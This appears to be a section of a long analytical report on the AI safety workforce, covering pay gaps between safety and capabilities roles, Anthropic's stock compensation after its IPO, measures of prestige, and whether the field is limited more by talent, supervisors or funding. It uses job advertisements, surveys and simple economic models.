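Some of the difference in pay may come from experience. Anthropic asks alignment applicants for "some experience" of contributing to AI research projects, but prefers reinforcement learning applicants to have done machine learning research in industry. Experience can't explain the whole difference, though, because interpretability engineers need roughly five to ten years of building software, and the top of their pay range is still $290,000 below the top for reinforcement learning.

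The OpenAI advertisements are all for safety jobs, so they can't show whether the company pays capabilities researchers more. Among these jobs, the midpoint of the pay range is 27% higher for agent safety than for alignment oversight, a wider gap than the one between alignment and pre-training at Anthropic in January. The result of comparing one safety job with one capabilities job at each company could therefore depend heavily on which jobs were chosen.

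Pay could differ between teams even if their salary ranges were identical. If a company hired most interpretability scientists near $400,000 and most pre-training engineers near $800,000, both groups would fall within the range of $350,000 to $850,000. Only payroll records sorted by team and seniority could rule that out.

### How shares change the comparison

Posted salaries leave out stock, which makes up most of what Anthropic now spends on its staff. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, uses the company's amended filing for its share sale to put employee compensation at $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 a month for each employee. The Chinese news site DoNews, citing Business Insider, reports that $1.1 billion of this was stock. The rest was wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

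Divided among 5,300 employees, that comes to about $830,000 per person a year in stock and $450,000 in everything else. Both averages include salespeople and lawyers, and the filing's totals can't show whether safety researchers get more or less stock than their colleagues.

The $1.1 billion is also an accounting cost, which differs from what employees end up with. A company normally values a stock award when it grants it, then spreads that cost over the years the employee takes to earn the shares. If the share price later rises tenfold, the employee becomes much richer but the recorded cost stays the same.

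Anthropic's share sale shows how large that difference can be. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses the final prospectus to count 1.77 billion shares that employees have options to buy at a fixed price and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which turn into shares once the holder has met conditions such as staying long enough. Multiplying the 2.8 billion total by $83 gives $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee.

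The $43.9 million average is pre-tax wealth built up over several years, not typical pay, and it ignores what option holders must pay for their shares. If that price averaged $10, the total would fall by almost $18 billion. Early recruits also raise the average a great deal. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) cites a CNBC estimate that at least 400 early hires would have $100 million or more each. Fore adds that staff other than the founders could sell only up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

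For one person, yearly pay is roughly

salary + bonus + (shares granted × share price) ÷ years needed to earn them.

Two hypothetical researchers each have a salary of $400,000 and a stock award worth $1.6 million when they join, vesting evenly over four years. One joins when a share is worth $8 and gets 200,000 shares, while the other joins at $80 and gets 20,000. At a price of $83, the shares that vest each year are worth $4.15 million for the early recruit and $415,000 for the late one, bringing their total annual pay to about $4.6 million and $815,000. If the early recruit works on alignment and the late one on pre-training, the safety researcher earns more than five times as much because they joined when the share price was lower.

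At a company whose share price has risen this fast, total pay can depend more on when people joined than on the kind of work they do. A useful comparison would therefore have to match people by start date as well as seniority.

### What the largest offers reveal

Since 2025 the best-known pay figures in AI have been offers to a few capabilities researchers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta is a competitor, and Altman had reasons to make its recruiting look desperate. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026, after only a year.

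Packages like these usually depend on staying for several years, and sometimes on performance, so a researcher who leaves after one year may collect a small part of the reported sum. Reporters also hear about the largest offers because they are unusual. Suppose a company has 3,000 technical staff who earn $1 million a year each, and it replaces one of them with someone who earns $250 million a year. The average rises to $1.08 million, but the median is still $1 million. Nearly everyone deciding between safety and capabilities work would base that decision on the $1 million.

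The offers are better evidence of what companies think a few people are worth. A company that expects to spend tens of billions of dollars on computing can justify a huge salary for someone who might make that computing 5% more productive. No safety result brings in money so directly, which may be why there is no public report of a comparable offer to a safety researcher. Kabir makes the more relevant point that competition has pushed yearly pay, including shares, above $1 million for sought-after specialists.

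### Companies against non-profits, universities and governments

The pay gap between employers is much wider than the gap inside Anthropic. At $1.30 to the pound, the AI Security Institute's top salary of £145,000 is about $190,000. That is a little over half the bottom of Anthropic's range for alignment science in March 2026. The middle of Anthropic's range is about three times the middle of the institute's. The difference in living standards is smaller, because San Francisco is expensive and British civil servants have good pensions. But the figures also leave out Anthropic's shares, which would widen the gap.

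Non-profits cannot give their staff shares, and wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes make up only about 35% of what Anthropic spends on its staff. A non-profit that matched all of these would still spend only about a third as much per person, so matching the salaries in Anthropic's job advertisements would leave it far from competitive.

Pay at American non-profits is easier to check than pay at private companies. Most larger non-profits file a yearly public tax return, Form 990, which lists the pay of directors, senior staff and the five other best-paid employees earning over $100,000. The returns appear a year or more late and leave out most junior researchers. Job advertisements are a better source for junior pay, and a charity's advertised salary is close to its total pay. Many American public universities also have to disclose salaries, but a professor's salary may cover only nine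 months of the year and leave out income from consulting for companies. Doctoral students probably face the largest gap, since they do much of the research at universities for a stipend that is a small fraction of any salary in the table.

### The cost of matching company pay

Suppose that 300 researchers at safety non-profits earn $200,000 each, and that donors decide to give every one of them a rise of $300,000. The cost is

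300 × $300,000 = $90 million a year,

plus about $1.3 million for the employer's share of American payroll tax. The number 300 is plausible, since McAleese's list has 620 technical full-time equivalents, of whom 85 are at three frontier companies and 50 at the AI Security Institute. The salary of $200,000 is only an assumption.

The pay rise would bring each researcher to $500,000, the top of Anthropic's range for alignment science in March 2026 and the bottom of its range for reinforcement learning. It would not match Anthropic's stock awards, which cost an average of $830,000 a year per person. Adding that amount for each researcher would take another $249 million, for a total of about $340 million a year.

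At first, the $90 million buys no additional research, because the same 300 people are doing the work. It could justify its cost later if fewer of them leave and better candidates apply. Suppose 45 of the 300 would otherwise leave for companies each year, and the pay rise halves that number. Donors then retain 22 or 23 more people in the first year at about $4 million each, because most of the money goes to the 255 who would have stayed anyway. The cost per person retained falls if those people stay for several years, and falls further if they supervise others.

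Paying more only to researchers with an offer from a company would be much cheaper, but it would reward people for collecting offers and leave colleagues of equal ability on very different salaries. Donors could instead use the $90 million to fund 300 more researchers at a full cost of $300,000 each, but only if enough suitable people were available at the old salary.

Companies could also respond by raising pay. Anthropic spends $90 million on its staff about every five days, and raising all its compensation by 1% would cost about $68 million a year. Donors could not outbid a company determined to win. But most researchers are not the subject of bidding wars, and for someone with a family and a mortgage, going from $200,000 to $500,000 may matter more than going from $500,000 to $1.3 million.

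### Signs of prestige in publishing and universities

Prestige has no price, so measuring it means choosing signs that outsiders can observe. At conferences, the number of accepted safety papers is a poor sign, because it mostly reflects how many people submit them. A better one is

relative acceptance = safety's share of accepted papers ÷ safety's share of submitted papers.

If safety made up 5% of submissions and 6.4% of accepted papers, the ratio of the second share to the first would be 1.28, meaning that reviewers accepted safety papers 28% more often than the average paper. ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so someone could apply Silva and Oduro's classification method to both accepted and rejected papers. Even a ratio above one might mean only that safety authors write better papers.

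Awards are a more selective sign of prestige. In 2024, ICML gave one of its ten best-paper awards to an experiment on AI debate. In 2025, one of ICLR's three outstanding papers showed that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a model's answer. If about 5% of papers concern safety, 13 awards given at random would include fewer than one for safety on average. The two that safety papers won are a good result, but the sample is tiny, and a different pair of conferences might have none.

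Papers in fast-growing subjects tend to collect more citations, and research on language models has grown very fast. A fair comparison would therefore set safety papers against other language model papers from the same year. It would also have to account for work that both safety and capabilities researchers use, such as the early papers on training from human feedback. Those papers have enormous numbers of citations, largely because the technique made chatbots useful enough to sell.

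The number of professors in a field responds slowly to changes in the field's prestige. A new professor in 2026 typically began a doctorate about ten years earlier, when only a few dozen people worked on AI safety. A shortage of safety professors today therefore partly reflects the field's low standing, or small size, in the 2010s. In 2015 Andrew Ng, one of the best-known machine learning researchers, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2024 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's highest award for work on neural networks rather than safety, were publicly warning about extreme risks from AI. Their warnings must have made it easier for young academics to take up the subject.

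### Influence inside companies

A safety team has standing inside a company if it can get resources and affect what the company releases. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its Superalignment team the chips it asked for, which suggests the team had low standing, whatever its researchers were paid. In July 2026, OpenAI's former head of alignment took charge of the company's research as well as safety. That could mean that safety staff now influence all research, or that safety no longer has separate representation. Outsiders could tell which if they knew how often safety objections delay or change releases, but companies rarely publish that.

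Anthropic writes in its interpretability job advertisement that safety audits of its most capable models now use the team's methods, "with real deadlines". A team whose results come in before a release probably has more influence than one that publishes papers afterwards, but it may have to fit its work around the launch schedule. Anthropic also says that a lack of engineering and infrastructure now holds back the team's research, so the company evidently values the work enough to hire for it, but had not previously given the team all the engineers it needed.

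### Competition to enter the field

Many safety fellowships, which are training programmes lasting from a few weeks to several months, accept fewer than 3% of applicants, a lower rate than at any Ivy League university. This is a strong sign that young researchers find the field attractive. But people often apply to several fellowships, which makes each programme look more selective than the field is. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, which have 30 places each. Each programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but 150 people, or 15%, could get a place.

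A low acceptance rate may also mean only that applying is easy, and some fellowship organizers leave places empty because they think too few applicants are good enough. There is no comparable figure for capabilities jobs, which also attract far more applicants than there are openings. The fellowships are good evidence that safety research is no longer an embarrassing choice for a talented student, but much weaker evidence of what established researchers think of it.

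### Surveys of machine learning researchers

In a survey published in 2021, the political scientist Baobao Zhang and colleagues found that 68% of machine learning researchers thought AI safety should be prioritized more than it was. The 524 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and they answered in 2019, before most of the public had heard of language models.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues have asked a similar question three times. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the share hardly changed despite the great public interest of the following year. In both the survey published in 2021 and the 2023 survey, fewer than one in five of the people invited replied. If researchers who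 care about safety were more likely to reply, the true shares are lower.

People can want society to do more of something without admiring those who do it. Most people would like their country to have more nurses, but nursing still has lower status than surgery. A survey of prestige would ask researchers whether they would advise their best student to take a safety job, or which of two equally good candidates they would hire, one with safety papers and one with papers on making models more capable. Existing survey answers show that the field's aims have wide support and that few machine learning researchers oppose safety research itself.

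### Status within the safety field

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS research fellowship, argued in November 2025 that the AI safety field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than founders and people who build up organisations. He thinks this pushes potential founders out of the field and slows the growth of the organisations that would employ researchers.

Some evidence fits this view. Fellowships mostly select for research skill, and research managers are among the hardest people to recruit. Students who run safety groups at universities have some practice organising people, but most of them want to become researchers. Technical jobs usually pay better, so the students' preference may not be due to status.

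Another, simpler explanation for the shortage of managers is that the job takes years of experience, and few people have been in the field for long because it has doubled in size every three or four years. MATS reports that about 10% of those who took part before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, which is a high share if the field discourages founders. Kidd has seen many careers up close, but also runs the kind of organisation that would benefit if the field valued such work more.

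### Whether pay and status draw people away from safety

Some argue that pay and status pull able people into capabilities work. The highest salaries and offers go to people who make models more capable, who also have the satisfaction of seeing millions use what they built. Others argue that people choose safety work because they think it matters, and will accept less money to do it.

A simple model shows how both can be right. Let *m* be the yearly pay a person would give up to work on safety, *G* the pay gap between the two jobs, and *s* the money value that the person puts on the higher status of capabilities work. The person chooses safety if

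*m* > *G* + *s*.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 would give up no pay to work on safety, 30 would give up $100,000, 20 would give up $300,000 and 10 would give up $800,000, and that neither job has higher status. With a pay gap of $200,000, 30 people choose safety. If the gap grows to $500,000, only 10 do. The mission fully makes up for the lower pay for those 10, while the other 20 switch to capabilities because of pay. If safety gains status, *s* can become negative, and some of those 20 come back.

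The model could also explain why non-profits may lose more people to the companies' safety teams than to their capabilities teams. A researcher who cares about safety can move to a company, earn two or three times as much and keep working on the same problem, though with less independence and perhaps less freedom to publish. The pay gap between employers can therefore reduce the number of safety researchers outside companies without reducing the total.

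A sense of mission can also attract people to capabilities work. Anthropic looks for reinforcement learning engineers who "are committed to developing safe and beneficial systems", and for pre-training engineers with ambitious goals for AI safety. An applicant with those motives could take a safety or a capabilities job with a clear conscience, and might well choose the better-paid one. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, but the company still pays very well, so its recruiting success can't show whether the work or the pay matters more.

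### Moves between employers and between the two kinds of work

Records of actual moves would be better evidence than stated motives. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks public career profiles, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Anthropic has the stronger reputation for safety, which fits the view that mission matters. But it was also the youngest of the three companies and had a fast-rising share price, so someone interested only in money might have made the same move. The figures also don't separate safety staff from everyone else.

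Individual researchers have moved for both reasons, and in both directions. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 after a public dispute over its safety priorities and joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic three months later to concentrate on alignment, then left after about half a year for Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company. Even the researcher whom Meta recruited for a reported $1 billion left after a year.

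Most newcomers seem to stay in safety. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. This figure includes people at companies, so it can't show how many non-profit researchers later leave for better pay. MATS is also one of the most selective programmes, and less selective, shorter or remote fellowships may well keep fewer people in the field.

Safety and capabilities work require similar enough skills that many engineers could easily switch between them. Anthropic tells applicants for its interpretability job that they need no research experience and that the job's training runs look much like pre-training. An engineer from a capabilities team could start with little retraining, and an interpretability engineer could move as easily to a better-paid job in reinforcement learning.

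Because capabilities teams are much larger than safety teams, comparing the rates at which people switch between them can mislead. Suppose a company has 1,000 capabilities researchers and 50 safety researchers. In one year, 2% of the capabilities researchers move to safety, and 10% of the safety researchers move to capabilities. The safety team gains 20 people and loses five, so it grows by 15, or 30%, even though safety researchers are five times as likely to switch.

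The dated lists of named researchers needed to measure a company's growth would also show these moves. Career profiles could show where each person worked, and papers or team pages could show some of their research topics. Researchers who move to capabilities teams and stop publishing would be the hardest to follow, because in these records they look the same as people who have left the field. Assuming that they all left would understate the loss of safety researchers to capabilities work.

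## How to tell a shortage of people from a shortage of money

Donors could get more safety research by spending more only if there are suitable people left to hire. A large pay gap between companies and non-profits doesn't show that such people are available.

### Talent, funding and binding constraints

A field has a funding constraint when suitable people and projects exist but nobody pays for them. It has a talent constraint when more money would buy little extra research because employers can't find suitable people at any pay they could feasibly offer. The binding constraint is the input that, if increased, would raise research output most for the same cost. It could be supervisors' time, good ideas or computing power, rather than money or researchers in general.

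Talent and funding constraints sound like opposites, but money buys labour. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, starts from the identity

*E* = *N* × *w*,

where *E* is spending on research staff, *N* is the number of researchers and *w* is their average pay. Romer was criticising American programmes that subsidised companies' research. To a single company, a subsidy is a way to hire more scientists. But if the country has a fixed number of scientists, companies can only hire them from one another, and the whole subsidy goes into higher pay.

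How much of the extra money goes to higher pay instead of more researchers depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. If this elasticity is *ε* and employers spend all the extra money on staff, the number of researchers is proportional to *E*^(*ε* / (1 + *ε*)), where *E* is total spending on staff. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the spending brings in 15% more researchers and raises pay by 74%. With an elasticity of 2, it brings in 59% more and raises pay by 26%.

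A field is therefore talent-constrained if the supply of researchers responds weakly to pay over the period that matters. Few people can retrain within a year, but over ten years students can choose a different subject because of the pay. Romer doubted that even students would respond much, because they knew little about salaries. An assistant asked 60 leading science and engineering departments for application materials, and none sent any information on what their graduates earned, even after a second request.

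*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found from American wage data that government research spending significantly raised scientists' pay. AI safety is much smaller than American science as a whole, and it can recruit from a large pool of machine learning researchers. If one in fifty of Aschenbrenner's 100,000 researchers moved to safety, they would add 2,000 people to McAleese's 620 in the field. The supply of safety researchers should therefore respond more to pay than the national supply of scientists does, except in jobs that need years of safety experience.

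Raising pay to attract one person can be expensive, because fairness may require raising it for everyone in the same job. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives the example of an organisation that raises the pay of ten equally paid staff by 10% to attract an eleventh. The new person earns 1.1 times the old salary, and the other ten rises together add one more old salary, so the hire costs about twice the old salary.

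Some employers have had money and still failed to hire. In *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013), the charity evaluator GiveWell explained that it had enough money for more staff and was trying to find them. That same year, Nick Beckstead, then a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote that such groups were "short on scalable methods of turning money into great people", according to the blog post *Talent or Money?* (2013). He thought they lacked people who could make progress on important problems without much management.

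80,000 Hours has also defined an organisation as talent-constrained if someone who could take an important job there would usually contribute more by taking it than by earning money elsewhere and donating to the organisation. This definition is useful to a person choosing between those two options, but it depends on how much that person could earn. If companies doubled their pay, a safety non-profit could stop being talent-constrained in this sense even if hiring remained just as hard. 80,000 Hours acknowledges a version of this problem.

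### Too many juniors and too few supervisors

A field can have too few experienced people and, at the same time, more beginners than it can employ. In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders told MATS that the lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers was a major obstacle to growth. Employers therefore chose people who needed little supervision, so promising juniors had trouble finding work even where there was money to pay them.

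Fast growth alone can cause a shortage of supervisors. If a field doubles in size every *D* years and nobody leaves, the share of people with at least *T* years of experience is 2^(−*T*/*D*). Suppose supervising takes eight years of experience. Then 25% of people are experienced enough in a field that doubles every four years, but only about 6% are in one that doubles every two years. With four juniors to each supervisor, 20% of the staff have to be supervisors. Only the slower-growing field can meet that, and it needs 80% of its experienced people to be willing and able to supervise.

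Consider a hypothetical organisation with three senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors. A senior costs $400,000 a year and a junior $200,000. There are 30 suitable juniors who would work there, including those it already employs. The number of juniors at work is the smallest of

- (budget − $400,000 × seniors) ÷ $200,000,
- 4 × seniors, and
- the number of suitable juniors.

With a budget of $2.4 million, the organisation is short of money, because after paying the seniors it can afford only six juniors, although it could supervise 12. If the budget were $5.2 million, it would be short of supervisors. It could pay 20 juniors but supervise only 12, so it would leave $1.6 million unspent.

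| Change | Short of money (6 juniors at work) | Short of supervisors (12 juniors at work) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million more a year | 5 more juniors | No change |
| Ten more suitable junior applicants | No change | No change |
| One more supervisor, paid from the budget | 2 fewer juniors | 4 more juniors |

When money is short, hiring a supervisor means hiring two fewer juniors. The model excludes the seniors' own research, which would make up for some of this loss. A second $1 million would add only one more junior, because by then all 12 places would be full. A single large grant can therefore turn a shortage of money into a shortage of supervisors.

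Ten more applicants add no researchers in either case. They let the organisation be choosier, but if ability follows a bell curve, they would raise the average ability of its juniors by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, even if the organisation could rank applicants perfectly. A training programme that produces only juniors could have excellent graduates and still add very little research here.

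The "no change" from $1 million when supervisors are short depends on an assumption about pay. Suppose a fourth senior would come for $700,000, and the organisation then had to pay the other three the same. The seniors would cost $2.8 million, leaving enough for 12 juniors without the grant, as before, and for all 16 with it. Each of the four additional juniors would effectively cost $600,000, three times the usual amount, because the organisation would also be spending its reserve. Whether the organisation is talent-constrained depends on whether that price is feasible.

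### Signs of each shortage, and how they mislead

Outsiders rarely see an organisation's budget, supervisors and applicants together, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as vacancies that stay open. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) treats a labour shortage as a situation in which employers want more workers than they can find at current pay. Pay would normally rise until the shortage disappeared, but if demand keeps growing, pay can rise steadily and never catch up.

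Suppose employers want 100 more researchers each year at any given level of pay, and each $10,000 rise in pay reduces the shortage by 20 people. Pay then has to rise by $50,000 a year to keep the shortage from growing. If employers raise pay by $500 a year for each unfilled post, pay rises that fast once 100 posts are unfilled, and the shortage stays at that level. If they raise it by $1,000 for each unfilled post, the shortage settles at 50 posts, but pay still rises by $50,000 a year. A lasting shortage can therefore be partly due to employers responding slowly to unfilled posts when they set pay.

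Organisations that hire easily also have vacancies. One that makes 40 hires a year and takes four months to fill each post will have about 13 vacancies at any time. How long similar posts stay open is better evidence of a shortage of people than how many are open. But even a post that stays open for a year may do so because the employer can't afford to pay the going rate.

Another sign is that employers reject applicants who meet their standard. This suggests that they aren't short of suitable applicants, but they could be short of supervisors rather than money. The organisation in the model turns away 24 suitable juniors when it is short of money and 18 when it is short of supervisors. An observer would have to ask what the organisation would do with another salary to tell the two cases apart. Employers can also quietly raise their standard when they get more applicants, and then report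 that few people meet it.

The rejection rate alone does little to distinguish a shortage of people from a shortage of money. 80,000 Hours estimates that a typical application process accepts 1% to 10% of applicants, so an employer that accepted three times that share would still reject at least 70%.

Good proposals that get no funding are the most direct sign of a shortage of money. But good proposals may also go unfunded because the funder has too few staff to assess them, and applicants and funders often disagree about which proposals are good. The number of proposals also changes with the money available. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines the US National Institutes of Health, whose budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat. It points out that researchers submit more proposals when grants become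 more generous and also, in the short run, when an agency cuts the number of awards, to improve their chances.

Suppose an agency funds 100 of 300 proposals, then cuts its awards to 80, and worried researchers submit 450 proposals. Rejections rise from 200 to 370, although the agency funds only 20 fewer projects and the number of researchers hasn't changed. Freeman and Van Reenen also found that the sudden growth and slowdown caused serious problems in the research job market, and they recommend increasing funding smoothly. A field short of money this year may not be able to use twice as much money next year.

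Rising pay suggests that employers are competing for too few people, but in AI safety the competition may come from outside the field. In Arrow's model of several kinds of worker who can partly replace one another, growing demand for one kind raises pay for all of them. Companies that want more capabilities researchers can therefore push up the pay of safety researchers, even if demand for safety researchers isn't growing. A non-profit with a fixed budget then has to employ fewer people, so rising pay can be a cause of its shortage of money. Flat pay is also ambiguous, because an employer that is short of people may still refuse to pay a newcomer more than existing staff.

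Senior posts that stay open for a long time, rising senior pay and unspent grants point to a shortage of senior people. If supervisors have room on their teams and suitable applicants they want to hire, but proposals go unfunded, that points to a shortage of money. These signs are more useful together than separately.

### Asking leaders what a hire is worth

A more direct method is to ask leaders how much money they would trade for a hire. The best-known surveys of this kind covered effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and whose donors have funded a lot of AI safety work. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism in 2018?* (2018) asked how much money an organisation would need to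 make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years, if that person couldn't work for anyone else either.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people at a later leaders' meeting how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for leaving the post empty.

| Survey and loss | Measure | Junior hire | Senior hire |
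|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, recent hire for three years | Median | $250,000 | $1 million |
| 2018, recent hire for three years | Median | $450,000 | $3 million |
| 2024, first choice instead of second | Mean | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024, post left empty | Mean | $272,222 | $1.45 million |

In the 2018 survey, respondents also estimated how much Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, should pay to add someone who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. Leaders rated their own organisations as more constrained by talent (2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4) than by funding (1.5).

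People took these results as strong evidence that money mattered less than talent. But 80,000 Hours had little confidence in the figures for recent hires, and its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) advised against relying on them for career decisions. Most respondents answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and the 2018 figures for senior hires ranged from $380,000 at the tenth percentile to $20 million at the ninetieth. Only a few respondents worked on AI.

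The most damaging criticism is that an organisation that can easily raise money will ask for a huge sum because it has little use for more money, not because the employee is exceptional. When the hypothetical organisation is short of supervisors, losing one senior means losing the work of four juniors, and no amount of extra money at current pay makes up for that. When it is short of money, losing the same senior frees enough salary to hire two more juniors, so, ignoring the senior's own research, it needs no compensation. The answers can therefore differ enormously for two equally good employees.

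The question also concerned people whom the organisation had already found, trained and learned to trust. A new hire would be worth less, because senior staff would have to spend time doing all of that again. Management time can also magnify small differences between candidates. In 80,000 Hours' example, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing, so the best candidate contributes five times as much as the next despite producing only 36% more.

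Such differences could explain why an organisation might value its last hire highly and still turn away the next applicant. 80,000 Hours proposed a better question, asking leaders to choose between a strong new applicant and a sum of money they could give to any organisation. Because they could give the money away, even leaders of well-funded organisations would still have reason to value it.

The 2024 figures are lower partly because the questions no longer assumed that the person would be lost to everyone for three years, and because comparing the first choice with the second allows for a replacement. Respondents still found the questions confusing. Their organisations also estimated that they could use $86 million more in the following year before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective. The same leaders placed a high value on good hires and wanted much more money, as one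 would expect if both were scarce. Few of these organisations did safety research, so the figures are mainly useful for learning how to design such surveys.

### Why doubling researchers may not double progress

Even when a field can hire more people, its research output may grow more slowly than its workforce. Growth economists often model research output as proportional to *L*^*λ*, where *L* is the number of researchers and *λ* measures how well the work divides among them. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles output. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only about 41%, and doubling output takes four times as many researchers.

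The usual reason for a *λ* below 1 is that researchers duplicate one another's work. Later recruits may also be less suited to the work, and larger groups spend more time coordinating. In a very small field, *λ* could be close to 1 or higher, because a few more people can provide missing skills and check one another's results.

There is no good estimate of *λ* for safety research. The 2017 survey asked leaders a similar question. Their average answer, weighted by organisation size, was that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good and doubling their pool of good applicants 49% more, which correspond to exponents of about 0.36 and 0.58. These are guesses from only 18 people, many of whom did no research, but they suggest that leaders expected strongly diminishing returns to either input alone.

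If safety research has to speed up, the number of researchers it needs depends heavily on the exponent *λ*. Finishing five years of safety work in two, as in the made-up case near the start, takes 2.5 times as many researchers if *λ* is 1, 3.4 times as many if it is 0.75, and 6.25 times as many if it is 0.5.

Some people argue that the difficulty is worse than this, because certain problems need a long sequence of thought in which each step depends on the one before. A theorist may have to find the right concept before anyone can state the theorem, let alone prove it. If *A* years of the work have this form and *B* years' worth can be divided, then multiplying the workforce by *n* gives a total time of

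*A* + *B* / *n*.

If 1.5 of the five years of work must be done in sequence, finishing in two years takes seven times as many researchers. If more than two years must be done in sequence, no number of researchers is enough, and the only remedies are to start earlier, find a shorter route or slow capabilities research.

Much current safety work is experimental and easy to divide among teams. Ten teams can look for dangerous behaviour in ten models, or test one safeguard against ten kinds of attack, without waiting for each other. The organisations that MATS interviewed strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on established research agendas, which suggests that they had plenty of such work to hand out. But most of the technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experiments.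 If so, the experiments will need fewer people, and work that must be done in sequence will matter more.

Extra people can help even with sequential problems, by trying different starting points. If each independent researcher has a 5% chance of finding the right idea in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten researchers and 64% with twenty. This works only if they think independently. Twenty people who trained with the same few supervisors and follow the same agenda may be little more likely to succeed than ten.

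## What the evidence says about hiring and funding

Fellowships have become the usual way into AI safety research, and between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish one in 2026. That is about twice the 1,100 full-time equivalents McAleese counted in the whole field in September 2025. The field's largest funder has nearly tripled its grants in a year. Yet employers still leave posts empty for months, and some small research groups can't raise a few hundred thousand dollars.

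### More fellows than new jobs

MATS, the largest technical programme, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. In 2026 it began moving to three cohorts a year. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, lists weekly allowances of $1,250 for living costs and $2,000 for computing during MATS's 12-week programme, which total $39,000 per fellow before housing, meals and staff. Many mentors have research jobs at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, so fellowships also take up the time of senior people whom employers need as supervisors.

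Selective full-time programmes accept roughly 3% to 10% of applicants, and part-time remote ones closer to 20%, according to cleverhack. Anthropic's fellowship accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. Pivotal, a smaller research fellowship, has 129 alumni from seven cohorts and typically accepts about 3%, which implies more than 4,000 applications in all.

Most MATS fellows stay in the field, but results for other programmes are less certain. Of 647 current and former fellows at nine programmes, 72 (11%) went on to another fellowship. This was more common after ERA, a programme in Cambridge (20%), than after MATS (7%). Taking another fellowship can be sensible for someone who needs six months to change career, but it can also mean that nobody offered them a job. About 30 of the 647 worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams, though this count is based on quick and partly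 subjective judgements about people's jobs.

By a rough calculation, there may be between 1.6 and 4.4 fellows for each new AI safety job, before counting applicants from outside the programmes. If 2,000 people finish fellowships this year, a tenth of them go straight into another one, and 80% of the rest look for work in AI safety, 1,440 people will be looking. At 30% annual growth, a field of 1,100 people would add 330 jobs in a year, and a field of 3,000, which is closer to 80,000 Hours' estimate, would add 900. Competition may be milder than this because people who leave the field also create vacancies, some fellows are students who return to their degrees, and grants have grown much faster in 2026 than the field did in earlier years.

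MATS now also funds a residency after the fellowship, which employs researchers for 6 to 24 months at $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own research agendas. It takes up to 30 people a year, a small fraction of those who finish fellowships.

### What employers say they cannot find

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 felt they had to avoid bad hires because supervisors were so scarce. They relied mainly on having worked with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's word, and gave these more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications. Some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

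Not every employer fitted this pattern. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them. Frontier companies mostly used their own engineers to fill jobs building safety methods into products, because outsiders can't easily learn how the companies' systems work. For policy jobs, employers most wanted people with direct experience of government.

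John Teichman of MATS did all the interviews and analysis, and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS chose the organisations, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also has an interest in the answer. Its *Join our team* describes AI risk as the world's "most urgent and talent-constrained problem", and MATS needs donations to train people to work on it. But the main finding, that supervisors are scarce, is more believable because it is inconvenient for MATS. The programme trains mostly junior researchers, and a shortage of supervisors means that employers struggle to absorb them.

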